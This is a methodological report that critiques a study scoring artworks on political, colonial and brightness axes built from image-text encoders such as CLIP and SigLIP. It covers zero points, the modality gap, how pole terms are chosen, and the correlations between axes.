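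Boisnard uses the literary theorist Fredric Jameson's term *ideologeme* for a minimal distinction from which an ideology could later be built, but does not think that an encoder holds an ideology. The study also compares training datasets to archives in the philosopher Michel Foucault's sense. A dataset's regularities and omissions make some associations much more likely than others, but they do not determine what a model can produce.

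The most ambitious concept is *emergent bias*, which Boisnard argues arises from the way associations become entangled during training. On this account, counting the images or captions in the dataset would not reveal the bias, which becomes visible only when different encoders give very different scores to the same works. Research on algorithms commonly distinguishes statistical bias, a measurable departure from a reference distribution, such as too few pictures of one group, from normative bias, a departure from an ethical or political standard, such as discrimination by an institution. Boisnard argues that the results for the artworks fit neither category, because there is no correct distribution of political scores for paintings and no agreed standard for an objective reading of political engagement. Boisnard also holds that developers cannot correct emergent bias without changing the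 model's architecture.

Finally, Boisnard gives each encoder a label, following the historian Martin Jay's account of several "scopic regimes", or ways of seeing, in modern Western art:

- OpenCLIP is *entropic*, because it politicises by accident, through associations inherited from the web.
- OpenAI CLIP is *institutional*, because it reproduces the hierarchies of Western museums.
- SigLIP is *semiotic*, because it projects the vocabulary of contemporary theory onto visual forms, consistently but perhaps too systematically.

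Other research gives reason to doubt that CLIP can stand in for a human viewer of art. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), which Boisnard cites, used human judgements as a guide and found that CLIP often misses subtle failures in generated images, especially when the style is plausible but the content is wrong. It proposes training future models on richer material, such as art-historical records and expert commentary. Boisnard, by contrast, suspects that museum texts and criticism are already the source of some of the patterns in the artwork study.

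### The limitations Boisnard states

Boisnard considers 301 works enough to reveal trends between encoders but too few for robust statistical generalisation. The selection also reflects Boisnard's own criteria, which could introduce confirmation bias. Adding more works of contemporary, digital and non-European art would help test whether the results are stable.

Another limitation is that Boisnard mapped the embeddings with t-SNE, which flattens hundreds of dimensions into two. It keeps close neighbours together but distorts the larger layout, so the distance between two clusters on the map can be misleading. The study relies on these maps for its claim that Picasso's works bend towards the African masks while the masks do not bend towards Picasso. Boisnard asks readers to treat such "curvatures" as heuristic indications and recommends checking the cosine distances directly. Boisnard also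 did not systematically vary the t-SNE settings, which can change the map even though the encoders return the same embeddings every time.

The five word-list axes are not at right angles to one another, and Boisnard did not systematically measure how strongly they correlate. The pole terms, such as "colonialism", "domination" and "exoticism", also reflect what Boisnard calls "our own critical presuppositions". Other wordings would probably give different results, and Boisnard expects this would further confirm the thesis that distance in an embedding space is not a stable measure of meaning.

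The last limitation is that comparing encoders shows that they differ but not why. Boisnard accepts that the study cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. Doing so would require access to the private datasets, or experiments that change one factor at a time. The data may be the better place to start, since *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports a link between training data and bias in image-text encoders. The training loss could also explain some of the differences. As a baseline for SigLIP, Zhai and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on the same data, WebLI, but with the softmax loss. They compared the two on standard classification and retrieval tests. Scoring the artworks with such a pair of models would show how much of SigLIP's unusual pattern comes from its loss.

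## Why the share of images on one side of zero can mislead

The most striking results in the artwork study are percentages of works that score above zero, such as the 4% that count as political in OpenCLIP and the 59.4% in SigLIP. But a score of zero means that an image is equally similar to both pole terms, and a person might not see that image as halfway between political and apolitical.

On the brightness axis, OpenAI CLIP puts 97.7% of the works on the bright side of zero, although the corpus includes dark paintings by Rembrandt and Georges de La Tour. Its scores run from −0.018 for the darkest work to 0.129 for the brightest, so zero is near the dark end of the range and almost any picture lands on the bright side. SigLIP puts 77.2% of the works there. Boisnard treats the gap of 20 points as evidence of distinct sensitivities to light, but it could also come from where zero falls in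 each model's range of scores.

### A constant in every score

The analysis of the artwork scores from here on is this report's own, not Boisnard's. It starts from the mean embedding of the corpus, the average of all the image embeddings. Call it m (the letter stood for the midpoint of the poles in an earlier calculation). Subtracting m from an image's embedding and adding it back changes nothing, so the score splits into two terms:

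x · (b − a) = (x − m) · (b − a) + m · (b − a)

The first term depends on how the image differs from the corpus average, and it averages to zero across the corpus. The second term is the same for every image, so it equals the average score. It depends on the pole words, the encoder and the corpus as a whole.

This constant would be zero if the embeddings lay evenly around the origin, since m would then be zero, but they don't. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) examined a small CLIP model's embeddings of photographs and captions before normalisation. They found that the mean image embedding was about as long as the typical distance between an image's embedding and that mean.

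Replacing the pole term b with another wording, b′, adds x · (b′ − b) to each score. That change has the same two parts: a constant, m · (b′ − b), and a remainder that differs between images. If the constant is large and the remainder small, the percentage of images on one side of zero can change a lot while their order hardly changes.

In an example from *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026), CLIP matches a photograph to "dog" when the choices are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but to "frog" when they are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". The new wording means the same thing, yet it moves the photograph across zero on an axis from frog to dog.

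### Moving the fifteen masks

The fifteen African masks all have negative political scores in OpenAI CLIP, from −0.0014 to −0.0279. Suppose that a new wording of the poles added the same amount to each score:

| Added to every score | Masks on the political side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 15 |

The order of the masks and the distances between them are the same in every row. An addition of 0.02 is about a third of the distance between the lowest and highest political scores in OpenAI CLIP, but it is small compared with the masks' cosines with the two phrases, which lie between 0.10 and 0.17. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives typical CLIP cosines of around 0.3 for an image with matching text and 0.1 for one with unrelated text. By that standard, neither phrase describes the masks well, and the sign of the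 score depends on which phrase matches slightly better.

OpenCLIP's political scores run from −0.146 to 0.019, with a midpoint of −0.064. The midpoint is −0.002 in OpenAI CLIP and 0.006 in SigLIP. The share of works on the political side of zero rises in the same order, from 4% in OpenCLIP to 33.3% in OpenAI CLIP and 59.4% in SigLIP. Adding 0.11 to every OpenCLIP score would leave only four works on the apolitical side.

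A large negative constant in OpenCLIP would explain this pattern, but the scores do not prove that there is one. OpenCLIP may associate most of these works with neutrality because of something in the works themselves. Lopsided results can also have other causes. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that CLIP assigns some ImageNet labels far more often than others, and attributed much of this to confusion between similar categories.

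The two encoders rank the masks differently, regardless of where zero falls. In SigLIP, four of the top ten works are masks. In OpenAI CLIP, about a hundred works score above zero and none of them is a mask, so every mask ranks outside the top third. Adding a constant to all of either encoder's scores would not change these rankings.

SigLIP's 6.9% for human bodies is harder to interpret. The scores below zero for Schiele's and Bacon's distorted bodies fit the bias towards realism that Boisnard proposes, but they also fit a zero point so high that hardly any work exceeds it. Checking whether these paintings rank below the landscapes in the corpus would be more informative.

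### The gap between images and texts

One source of the constant is the *modality gap*, the separation between the regions of the space where an encoder places different kinds of data (modalities), such as images and text. *Mind the Gap* (2022) named the phenomenon after finding CLIP's images and texts in two completely separate regions. Wang and Martens (2024), in *The What and Why of Text-Image Modality Gap in CLIP Models*, give the example that a picture of an orange can be closer to a picture of an apple than to the words "a fresh orange". SigLIP has a gap too. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, tested eight SigLIP models and could separate images from texts perfectly in all of them.

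Before training, images and texts form two tight clusters with a gap between them. Training appears to leave this gap open because the loss is almost zero once each image is closer to its own caption than to any other, even if the clusters have not met. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, training first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap and then aligns images with texts only in the remaining directions. This leaves the gap at right angles to all the differences within each cluster.

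In that ideal case the gap would have no effect on an axis, because the axis b − a is a difference between two texts and its dot product with the gap would be zero. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) reports measurements that support the ideal case as an approximation.

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found a single direction that accounts for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean in CLIP and SigLIP. Before classification, they subtracted the images' average position along this direction from every image. This shifts each label's score by the same amount for all images, but the amount differs between labels. The shift changed 27.07% of the predicted labels. Average accuracy fell only from 60.71% to 58.65%, because some of the changes corrected errors and others replaced one wrong label with another.

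The same arithmetic applies to two poles. Suppose the images' average position along the gap direction is 0.5, and the poles are at −0.40 and −0.44. The gap then contributes 0.5 × (−0.44 + 0.40) = −0.02 to every image's score, which is as large as the shift that moved ten masks.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show that such constants can determine which labels images are assigned to. They deliberately moved CLIP's image and text embeddings too far towards each other and calculated the constant that this added to each label's score. Across ten image collections, a label's constant had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of images the label gained. Subtracting the constants made the predictions less concentrated on a few labels.

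### Putting images and texts on one axis

Paintings and their catalogue entries have different mean embeddings, so their scores on the same axis include different constants. Suppose the paintings average −0.02 and the entries average 0.06. An entry at 0.03 then looks more political than a painting at −0.01, even though the entry is below the average for its group and the painting is above the average for its own. Subtracting each group's own mean gives −0.03 for the entry and 0.01 for the painting. Subtracting one overall mean from both would leave them in the misleading order.

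Images and texts can cover different ranges even when their means match, so *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) adjusts their standard deviations as well as their means.

Sharma and Saxena searched a mixed pool of images and captions for the caption that belonged to an image, or the reverse, but items of the same kind as the query crowded out the correct match. Centring images and texts separately raised the quality of the ranking from 0.0002 to 0.2417 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a large improvement but still a low score. Even then, the two kinds of data remained distinguishable in 21 of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. Small differences between a painting and a text on the same axis therefore deserve little weight, even with separate centring.

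### What the spread of scores measures

Boisnard ranks the encoders by coherence using the standard deviation of their scores, which also depends on the distance between the poles and on the encoder's scale. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for rating image captions, multiplies CLIP's cosines by 2.5 to make them easier to read. Multiplying the artworks' scores in the same way would make them 2.5 times as spread out without making the encoder any less coherent.

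SigLIP's narrow spread might come from its training loss. Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, compared encoders on 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking and running. They report that SigLIP gives competing labels more similar scores than CLIP-type models do, and suggest this is because its loss does not make labels compete. The evidence is weak because a model that cannot tell the categories apart will also give them similar scores, and with simple prompts SigLIP was right only 36.5% of the time, close to chance for three categories.

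A wide spread can be a good sign. An encoder that gave every painting the same score would be useless, though its scores would have a standard deviation of zero. The encoders in the artwork study are deterministic, so the spread reflects differences between works, not noise from repeated measurement, and those differences may be what the axis should pick up. To test coherence, a researcher needs a quantity that should stay the same, such as the score of one painting across several good photographs of it.

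The ranking of the encoders by how widely their scores spread can also change with the axis. SigLIP has the lowest average standard deviation of the three, but its political scores cover a range of 0.091, compared with 0.059 for OpenAI CLIP.

### Other ways to report the scores

Ranking the scores removes both the constant and the encoder's scale, but it also discards the distances between scores, so it is appropriate only if order is all that matters. Among the masks in OpenAI CLIP, the twelfth and thirteenth scores differ by 0.00008 and the last two by 0.0057, about seventy times as much, yet each pair is one rank apart.

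Centring on the corpus means subtracting the average score from every score, which preserves the distances between scores and requires no access to the embeddings. Centred scores support comparisons within the corpus, for instance that a Dix is more political than a Hopper according to a given encoder. They cannot show where the corpus as a whole falls on the axis, because its average is zero by construction, whether it contains a hundred war posters or a hundred still lifes. Centred on their own average, six of the fifteen masks are on the political side and nine on the apolitical side, whatever constant the encoder had added. Centred scores also change whenever the corpus does, so adding the contemporary and non-European works that Boisnard recommends would alter the score of every painting already in it.

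Standardised scores are centred scores divided by their standard deviation. Using them assumes that axes differ in spread because of scale, not because of the works. If an axis is irrelevant to the corpus, this assumption can fail badly, and standardising makes meaningless differences look as large as those on a useful axis. A study that reports standardised scores should also report the original standard deviations.

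A neutral reference set is the only one of these remedies that allows a statement about the whole corpus. The researcher scores a separate collection of images with the same encoder and pole terms, then subtracts that collection's average. If r is the mean embedding of the reference set,

x · (b − a) = (x − m) · (b − a) + (m − r) · (b − a) + r · (b − a)

Subtracting the last term removes the score that the encoder and the wording give an average reference image. The middle term remains, and it measures how much the corpus as a whole differs from the reference set.

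It is hard to decide what counts as neutral. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) estimates its means from about 10,000 images, 10,000 longer texts and 10,000 search queries drawn from several public datasets. It needed a separate mean for one dataset with unusually short queries, so the length of a text can matter. The style of an image also matters. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) corrected an OpenCLIP model's bias toward certain labels using an estimate based on the model's general training data. The estimate suited photographs, but on sketches the correction lowered accuracy from 92.25% to 89.50%.

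Ordinary web photographs would therefore be a risky reference for paintings. A large and varied sample of other artworks would be closer in style, but the question would then be whether this selection is more political than art in general. Such a sample would also help interpret OpenCLIP's 4%. If almost all of several thousand unrelated artworks also fell on the apolitical side, the figure would reflect the encoder and the two phrases far more than these 303 works.

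## What the pole terms assume, and where else they can come from

What an axis measures depends on its pole terms, even after the zero point is corrected. Boisnard acknowledges that these terms carry presuppositions. Some are ideas about art and politics. Others come with the method, because anyone who subtracts one list of words from another makes assumptions about how the lists relate and how the encoder learned the words.

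### Whether the poles are opposites

A two-pole score counts closeness to one pole as distance from the other. That works for hot and cold, since nothing is both. But the colonial axis runs from words such as "aesthetic" and "decorative" to words such as "colonialism" and "exploitation", and an ivory carving made for a colonial governor could fit both ends. The usual opposite of "aesthetic" would be something like "functional", and the opposite of "colonial" might be "independent". Setting "aesthetic" against "colonial" relies on an argument from postcolonial criticism that admiring an object's form distracts from how a museum came to own it. The scores can't test whether that argument is right, because the axis is built on it.

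Other axes in the artwork study have similar problems. The conflict axis contrasts explicit violence with implicit power and oppression, which are both kinds of conflict, so it has no place for a peaceful picture. The power axis sets "order" against "authority", but a royal portrait may well present a king's authority as the source of order.

One way to avoid the assumption is to score the two concepts separately. Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, scored 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago for "naked" and "nude". The art historian Kenneth Clark associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a confident body, while the critic John Berger argued that a naked body becomes a nude when it is seen as an object. When the images were plotted by their two CLIP scores, they lay close to a rising diagonal, so images that scored higher for "naked" generally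 also scored higher for "nude". Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso had the highest score for both. On an axis from naked to nude, its two high scores would largely cancel out. The small departures from the diagonal were still informative. A reclining odalisque by Jules Joseph Lefebvre was more nude than naked, and Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)* was more naked than nude.

The same check is possible for the fifteen African masks, because Boisnard publishes each mask's OpenAI CLIP cosines with both "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". The two sets of cosines have a correlation of 0.82, which means that a mask closer to one phrase is usually closer to the other. Some of this correlation must come from the component that nearly all text embeddings share, so even good opposites could show a positive correlation. Comparing the masks with an unrelated phrase would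 show how much of the correlation is not specific to these two phrases.

### Whether each pole is one idea

Averaging several words makes sense if they express one idea. In the colonial pole, "exploitation" is something people do to others, "exoticism" is a way of depicting those people, and "otherness" is a relation between them and the viewer. A Gauguin painting of Tahiti and a photograph of miners could receive the same score, the painting because it matches "exoticism" and the photograph because it matches "exploitation".

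The second pole of the body-and-norm axis is a more awkward mixture because it groups "sexuality" with "violence" and "trauma". A tranquil nude could move towards that pole because of "sexuality" alone. OpenAI CLIP's 87.8% on this side may therefore partly reflect how many nudes the corpus contains.

Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, test whether an axis is consistent. They remove one word at a time from a pole, rebuild the axis from the remaining words and take the cosine between the removed word and the new axis. The cosine should be positive if the word came from the second pole and negative if it came from the first. They average the cosines for each pole, reversing the sign for the first, and call the axis consistent if neither average is below zero.

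With GloVe, a set of word embeddings, 503 of 723 axes passed. The axes for compass directions, such as east and west, were among the worst failures. With BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence, the failures also included the axis between lower-class and upper-class.

The test is easy to pass, because a missing word only has to fall on the right side on average. It also can't show that a pole expresses the intended idea. "Sexuality" and "suffering" might point the same way only because critics use both words about the same artists.

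### Whether one pole is the default

People tend to label what they find unusual. A writer may call a woman "a female composer" but a man just "a composer". Linguists call the labelled case *marked* and the default *unmarked*. The pole terms "political engaged" and "apolitical neutral" differ in the same way, since someone writing captions might call a poster political but would be unlikely to call a picture of a bowl of fruit apolitical.

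In *Whose Centre Holds?*, Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus (2026) tested whether such a difference affects race axes in word embeddings. They made one pole from sub-Saharan African names and the other from European names, then scored 180 everyday words with no obvious connection to race. On a symmetrical axis, these words should spread evenly around zero. In an embedding built from Wikipedia and other general text, at least 99 percent of them fell on the European side, whichever set of names they used. The lean was much weaker in embeddings from South African news and Google News. When they redrew the axis 1,000 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the names, the words' average score stayed on the European side every time in all three embeddings.

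They interpret this as evidence that the embeddings encode whiteness as the norm. Word frequency explains a small part of the result. When they used rarer everyday words, the lean nearly vanished in the South African embedding and became a modest lean towards the African names in Google News for most sets of names. Every axis also adds a constant to its scores, which can produce a lean whatever the poles mean. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust zero as a neutral point when one pole is a social default.

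Ohamadike and colleagues also found that one pole can dominate the ranking. The score is x · b − x · a. If similarity to b varies widely across the corpus but similarity to a hardly varies, items fall on the axis in mostly the same order as their similarity to b. In 87 percent of their comparisons, the pole with the more variable similarities had the stronger influence on the two-pole score.

The masks show a mild version of this. Their political scores correlate at 0.48 with their cosines for "political engaged", but at only −0.10 with their cosines for "apolitical neutral". Fifteen images are too few for a general conclusion, but any study can calculate these two correlations for its whole corpus.

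### Whether the words belong in captions

"Otherness" is common in academic criticism but rare in descriptions of pictures. CLIP's developers searched for captions containing any word that is reasonably frequent in Wikipedia, so "colonialism" was almost certainly among their queries. But it matters which pictures came with the word, and these may have been maps, book covers and conference posters more often than paintings.

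An abstract word can also match a picture in several ways. When Impett and Offert used CLIP to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "rhythm", it returned sheet music, audio equipment, graphic works with regular patterns and images that contained the letters of the word. This variety is welcome in a search engine, where a person can look at the results, but a score combines all these kinds of match in one number.

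Even the brightness axis uses some words in the wrong register for paintings. Its full pole terms are "deep shadow underexposed darkness" and "bright overexposed highlight luminosity". "Underexposed" and "overexposed" describe faults in photographs and would be out of place in a caption for a Rembrandt. "A dark painting" and "a bright painting" would be closer to the captions of most works in the corpus.

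Ordinary words can also have a sense the researcher did not intend. "Neutral" can mean uninvolved in politics, but in a caption it may just as easily describe beige walls. For OpenCLIP, a researcher can search LAION's public captions for the pole terms and see which images accompany them. Researchers cannot do this for OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP, because their training data are not public.

### Whether the words bring other associations

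Boisnard gives two examples of unwanted associations on the brightness axis. Kosuth's dark photographs of neon may score as bright in OpenAI CLIP because the word "neon" in captions links them to light. Six of Meidner's works are among the ten that score darkest in OpenCLIP, which Boisnard attributes to a link between "apocalypse" and darkness.

Approval and disapproval are a more general problem. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, inserted adjectives into captions such as "There is a bed" and measured how the match with the same photograph changed. With CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP's cosines, "African" lowered the median score by about 7 percent compared with a neutral adjective, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1 percent. Nothing in the photographs justified the difference. In a separate check of 480 pairs,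 which included other kinds of change, human judges usually rated both versions as equally good.

To look for a cause, Agarwal and colleagues built a *valence* direction in CLIP's text space, from words such as "bad" and "ugly" to words such as "good" and "beautiful". Adjectives nearer the negative end tended to lower scores more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between an adjective's position on this direction and its effect on the score. Valence is probably not the whole explanation, because "cheap" raised scores slightly and "expensive" lowered them by about 6 percent, even though "cheap" is the less flattering word.

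The colonial axis runs from mostly pleasant words, such as "aesthetic" and "timeless", to mostly unpleasant ones, such as "domination" and "exploitation". A gloomy painting with no colonial subject could therefore score towards the colonial pole. To find out how far an axis follows valence, a researcher can build the same direction, v, and take its cosine with the axis, d. If both have length 1, this removes the shared part:

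d′ = d − (d · v) v

The corrected axis is at a right angle to v. But exploitation is bad, so removing all disapproval from the axis may mean it no longer measures what a critic means by the word. It's better to report scores on both the original and corrected axes than to assume the corrected one is right.

### Why "political" and "apolitical" may be hard to separate

A negated phrase shares most of its words and its subject with the original. Ngan, Townsend and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Paraphrasing and Negation* that adding "not" to a caption changes its meaning completely but barely moves its embedding. On a benchmark that pairs real captions with negated ones, CLIP picked the real caption 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training with paraphrased and negated captions raised this to 78.1 percent.

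More training may not fully solve the problem. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that no embedding space that compares images and texts by cosine can represent both basic content and negation correctly. For negation to be correct, they require a text to be less similar to its own negation than to any other text. They also require two negated texts to be more similar to each other than the original texts are, because "not a dog" and "not a coat" both describe most pictures.

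Suppose the encoder places "not a dog" exactly opposite "a dog", and "not a coat" exactly opposite "a coat". Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the negated phrases are exactly as similar to each other as the originals are, when they should be more similar.

This proof doesn't rule out a useful axis from "apolitical" to "political". It concerns a space that handles every concept correctly at once, whereas an axis needs only one difference that separates the relevant images. "Apolitical" is also a word in its own right, and the axis also uses the contrast between "engaged" and "neutral". But it depends partly on a pair that differs only by a negating prefix, which is the kind of pair Bux and colleagues excluded.

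The usual remedy is to describe what the negative pole contains instead of what it lacks. But a researcher studying political art who replaces "apolitical" with "still life" or "decorative" assumes that still lifes and decoration are not political, which many art historians would dispute.

### Opposites from dictionaries

Researchers can take pairs from a general source instead of inventing their own. For SemAxis, An and colleagues began with pairs marked as antonyms in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. They removed phrases, non-English words and duplicate pairs, then asked crowdworkers whether the words in each remaining pair had opposite meanings. The majority rejected pairs such as "5" and "3". After the researchers also removed near-duplicates and pairs with missing words, 732 pairs remained.

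The check shows that most people accept the words as opposites, and the colonial axis lacks that evidence. But the pairs can still carry value judgements. One axis runs between "loose" and "monogamous", which turns a moral judgement about sex into a scale. A general list may also have no suitable pair for someone studying colonial art.

Lucy and colleagues fill each pole with synonyms and similar adjectives, about ten on average, from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. They don't add each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space because this can lose the intended sense. For example, on an axis between "green" and "experienced", "green" means "inexperienced", but its neighbours include "red".

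They then choose sentences in which each adjective has the right meaning. For each adjective, they collect up to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, hide it and have BERT estimate how likely its synonyms and antonyms are to fill the gap. They discard sentences where antonyms are more likely and average the adjective's embeddings over the 100 sentences that favour synonyms most. "The water was ___" would be a poor choice for "hot" because "cold" fits equally well.

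With standardised embeddings, this selection produced 512 consistent axes, compared with 468 for sentences chosen at random. Three student annotators also ranked its results as most closely related to a set of occupations. The method could be adapted to CLIP by selecting captions instead of encyclopedia sentences, but the poles would still depend on which words WordNet groups as similar and on how words are used in the source texts.

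Choosing better pole terms doesn't show what an association means, either. Lucy and colleagues found that health occupations were close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with sick people. A painting that condemns exploitation could score near the "exploitation" pole for the same reason.

### Words from a field, and names

Specialists can take terms from their own literature and ask a language model for more. This produces words that a general dictionary would miss. But a model given "colonialism, domination, exoticism" is likely to suggest "imperialism" and "orientalism", which come from the same body of criticism and so add terms without adding another point of view.

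Someone also has to check the suggestions, which can be difficult. Ohamadike and colleagues used GPT-5 to propose the everyday words for their test and asked five people to rate how neutral each one was. Agreement between the raters was no better than chance. The researchers then applied a strict cut-off to the average rating, but the disagreement suggests that it was not obvious which words were neutral, even among ordinary nouns.

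Names are another option, because they identify members of a group without describing them. *Anchoring race* (2026) compares several types of pole terms for race axes in three word embeddings. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable axes than the other categories, and their positions correlated most strongly with human ratings. American names transferred less well between embeddings. For political art, the equivalent would be artists' names, but the researcher would have to decide in advance which artists are political. The axis would also reflect each artist's style and period.

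### Letting human ratings adjust the axis

Ratings can correct an axis whose pole terms work badly. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, start with ordinary pole terms, such as "safe" and "dangerous", and then use people's ratings of other words. If people rate a dolphin at 2.1 for danger and a tiger at 4.9, the positions of the two words on the axis should reflect that difference. For words with embeddings wᵢ and ratings yᵢ, the method looks for a direction f that makes this sum small:

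J₁ = Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − k)²

The constants c and k convert the ratings to the scale of the embeddings. One version of the method adds a penalty, J₂, for moving away from the directions that the pole terms give, and minimises

α J₁ + (1 − α) J₂

where α sets how much the ratings count. Most categories in their object data contain about 50 rated words, far fewer than the dimensions of the space. Many different directions could then fit the ratings perfectly, so the penalty helps to choose between them. Testing on words that played no part in the fitting, as Erk and Apidianaki do, is essential for the same reason.

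The improvement was largest where the original pole terms did poorly. The original wealth axis rated tights and stockings too high, and the original size axis rated bees and ants too large. The adjusted axes corrected both errors.

Animal sizes are an easy case, because people's ratings can be close to the truth. Erk and Apidianaki point out that ratings suit cognitive science, which often studies human judgement, but that in social science the raters may have the biases a researcher wants to examine. Ratings of how colonial a painting looks would move the axis towards the raters' views. That would be useful for a study of museum visitors or curators, as long as the researcher states whose views they are.

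### Finding contrasts before naming them

A more radical approach is to start without any pole terms. Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra (2025), in *TOPol*, applied it to 9,986 Amazon reviews, using the internal vectors of the language model Gemma 3 4B. They sorted the reviews into 14 topics and searched each topic for contrasts in four steps:

1. Divide the reviews into two groups with similar vectors.
2. Take the direction between the two group averages.
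3. Remove that direction from the data and divide the reviews again.
4. Keep only the directions that pass a test of whether they can be reproduced on separate halves of the data.

The search produced 543 axes. It found one close to the contrast between low and high star ratings in every topic, although it had no access to the ratings. Another 106 axes were almost at right angles to that contrast, including one that separated reviews of computer accessories from reviews of audio equipment.

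This shows that a corpus can contain stable contrasts that nobody thought to name. However, a stable contrast is not necessarily an opposition. Computer accessories and audio equipment are different products, but few people would call them opposites. The procedure also always divides the reviews into two groups, even if the underlying variation is gradual or has three parts.

Presuppositions remain in the choice of corpus, the decision to split it in two and the threshold for stability, and naming the result fully reintroduces them. Gomez and colleagues could compare the words typical of each side, but paintings contain no such vocabulary, so an art historian would have to look at the two groups and decide what separates them. The artwork corpus is also about the size of one of the smaller review topics, and its most stable contrast might simply be between photographs and paintings.

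### Measurement error or part of the question

None of these methods removes every presupposition, so researchers have to decide what to do about the ones that remain. One view is that the choice of words is a source of measurement error, and that a good instrument gives similar readings when a researcher replaces one suitable word with another. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that developers optimise embeddings for prediction and retrieval, and that an embedding can do well at both and still be a poor scientific instrument. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes a measure of how reliable a list of pole terms is.

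Impett and Offert argue instead that anyone who analyses images with a model such as CLIP is also analysing the model's concepts, and that neither task is possible without the other. In one experiment they collected 10,000 Google Street View images at regular intervals across Paris and measured how closely each matched "A photo of Paris". Images from the centre scored much higher than those from the outskirts, and landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe scored especially high. The parts of Paris that best matched "Los Angeles" were on the outskirts. These scores reflect the tourist's image of Paris in CLIP's training data more than the city itself. Impett and Offert consider that image a proper subject for research, and better pole terms would not remove it.

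The two views apply to different kinds of change. Replacing "colonialism" with "colonial rule" should make little difference, and any difference it does make is error. Replacing "exploitation" with "exchange" changes the theory of what colonialism was. Averaging these two would mix accounts that historians have reasons to keep separate, so it would not bring the axis closer to a true measure of colonialism.

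Impett and Offert's argument that model and images are entangled also has a limit, because it doesn't identify why a particular artwork scores as political. The Paris experiment is convincing because the location of every photograph is known, so the uneven scores must come from the model and the prompt. Political art has no comparable record to check the scores against. When SigLIP scores a mask as political, the reason could be the mask, the captions of similar masks or the word "engaged".

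Boisnard's position is close to that of Impett and Offert, whom the artwork study quotes. Different results from other pole terms would support Boisnard's general thesis that embedding distances are unstable, but would weaken the specific findings. For example, if a new list of equally suitable words raised SigLIP's share of works on the colonial side from 9.2% to 60%, there would be little reason to believe that SigLIP resists colonial readings of art.

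A researcher can keep the theory and still reduce the error by stating the question before choosing the words. For the colonial axis, the question could be whether a work is closer to the vocabulary of postcolonial criticism than to that of formal appreciation. Words that fit this description are then interchangeable, and differences between their results count as error. A historian who rejects the opposition between the two vocabularies can still understand what the 9.2% refers to and can propose a different axis.

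## When several axes overlap

Boisnard used five more axes to strengthen the first results. Several axes that agree are stronger evidence than one if they measure different things. If the colonial axis and the power axis point in nearly the same direction, a painting that scores high on one will usually score high on the other, and the second score adds little evidence.

### The cosine between two axes

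Axes are directions, so the cosine that compares two embeddings can also compare two axes. If d₁ and d₂ both have length 1, it is d₁ · d₂. Suppose it is 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees, and an image's embedding moves by 0.10 along the first axis. Its score on the second axis then changes by

(0.10 d₁) · d₂ = 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05

The second score would stay the same if the cosine were zero and would fall by 0.05 if it were −0.5. Swapping the poles of one axis reverses the cosine's sign, so its absolute value shows how much the two axes overlap.

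The cosine between two axes depends on the pole terms and the encoder, not on any image. Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings together leaves every cosine score unchanged. A single number in an embedding therefore has no meaning of its own, but the angle between two axes is a real property of the encoder.

### The correlation between two sets of scores

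Two axes can also produce correlated scores because of the images. The covariance matrix of the corpus, Σ, records how much each of the embedding's numbers varies from image to image and which of them vary together. The correlation between the scores on two axes is

corr = d₁ᵀ Σ d₂ / √(d₁ᵀ Σ d₁ × d₂ᵀ Σ d₂)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number. If the images varied equally in every direction, the correlation would equal the cosine. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others.

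Axes at right angles can therefore have correlated scores. For example, an encoder might represent each painting as two numbers, with a dark–bright axis at (1, 0) and an indoors–outdoors axis at (0, 1). If both numbers have a variance of 1 across the corpus and a covariance of 0.6, the scores correlate at 0.6 although the cosine between the axes is zero. This could happen because most of the dark paintings in the corpus are interiors.

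The reverse also occurs. Keep the first axis at (1, 0), put the second at (0.5, 0.87) so that their cosine is 0.5, and let the two numbers vary independently. The first has a variance of 1. The correlation then depends on the variance of the second:

| Variance of the second number | Cosine between the axes | Correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

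The same two axes could look like duplicates in one museum's collection and nearly unrelated in another's.

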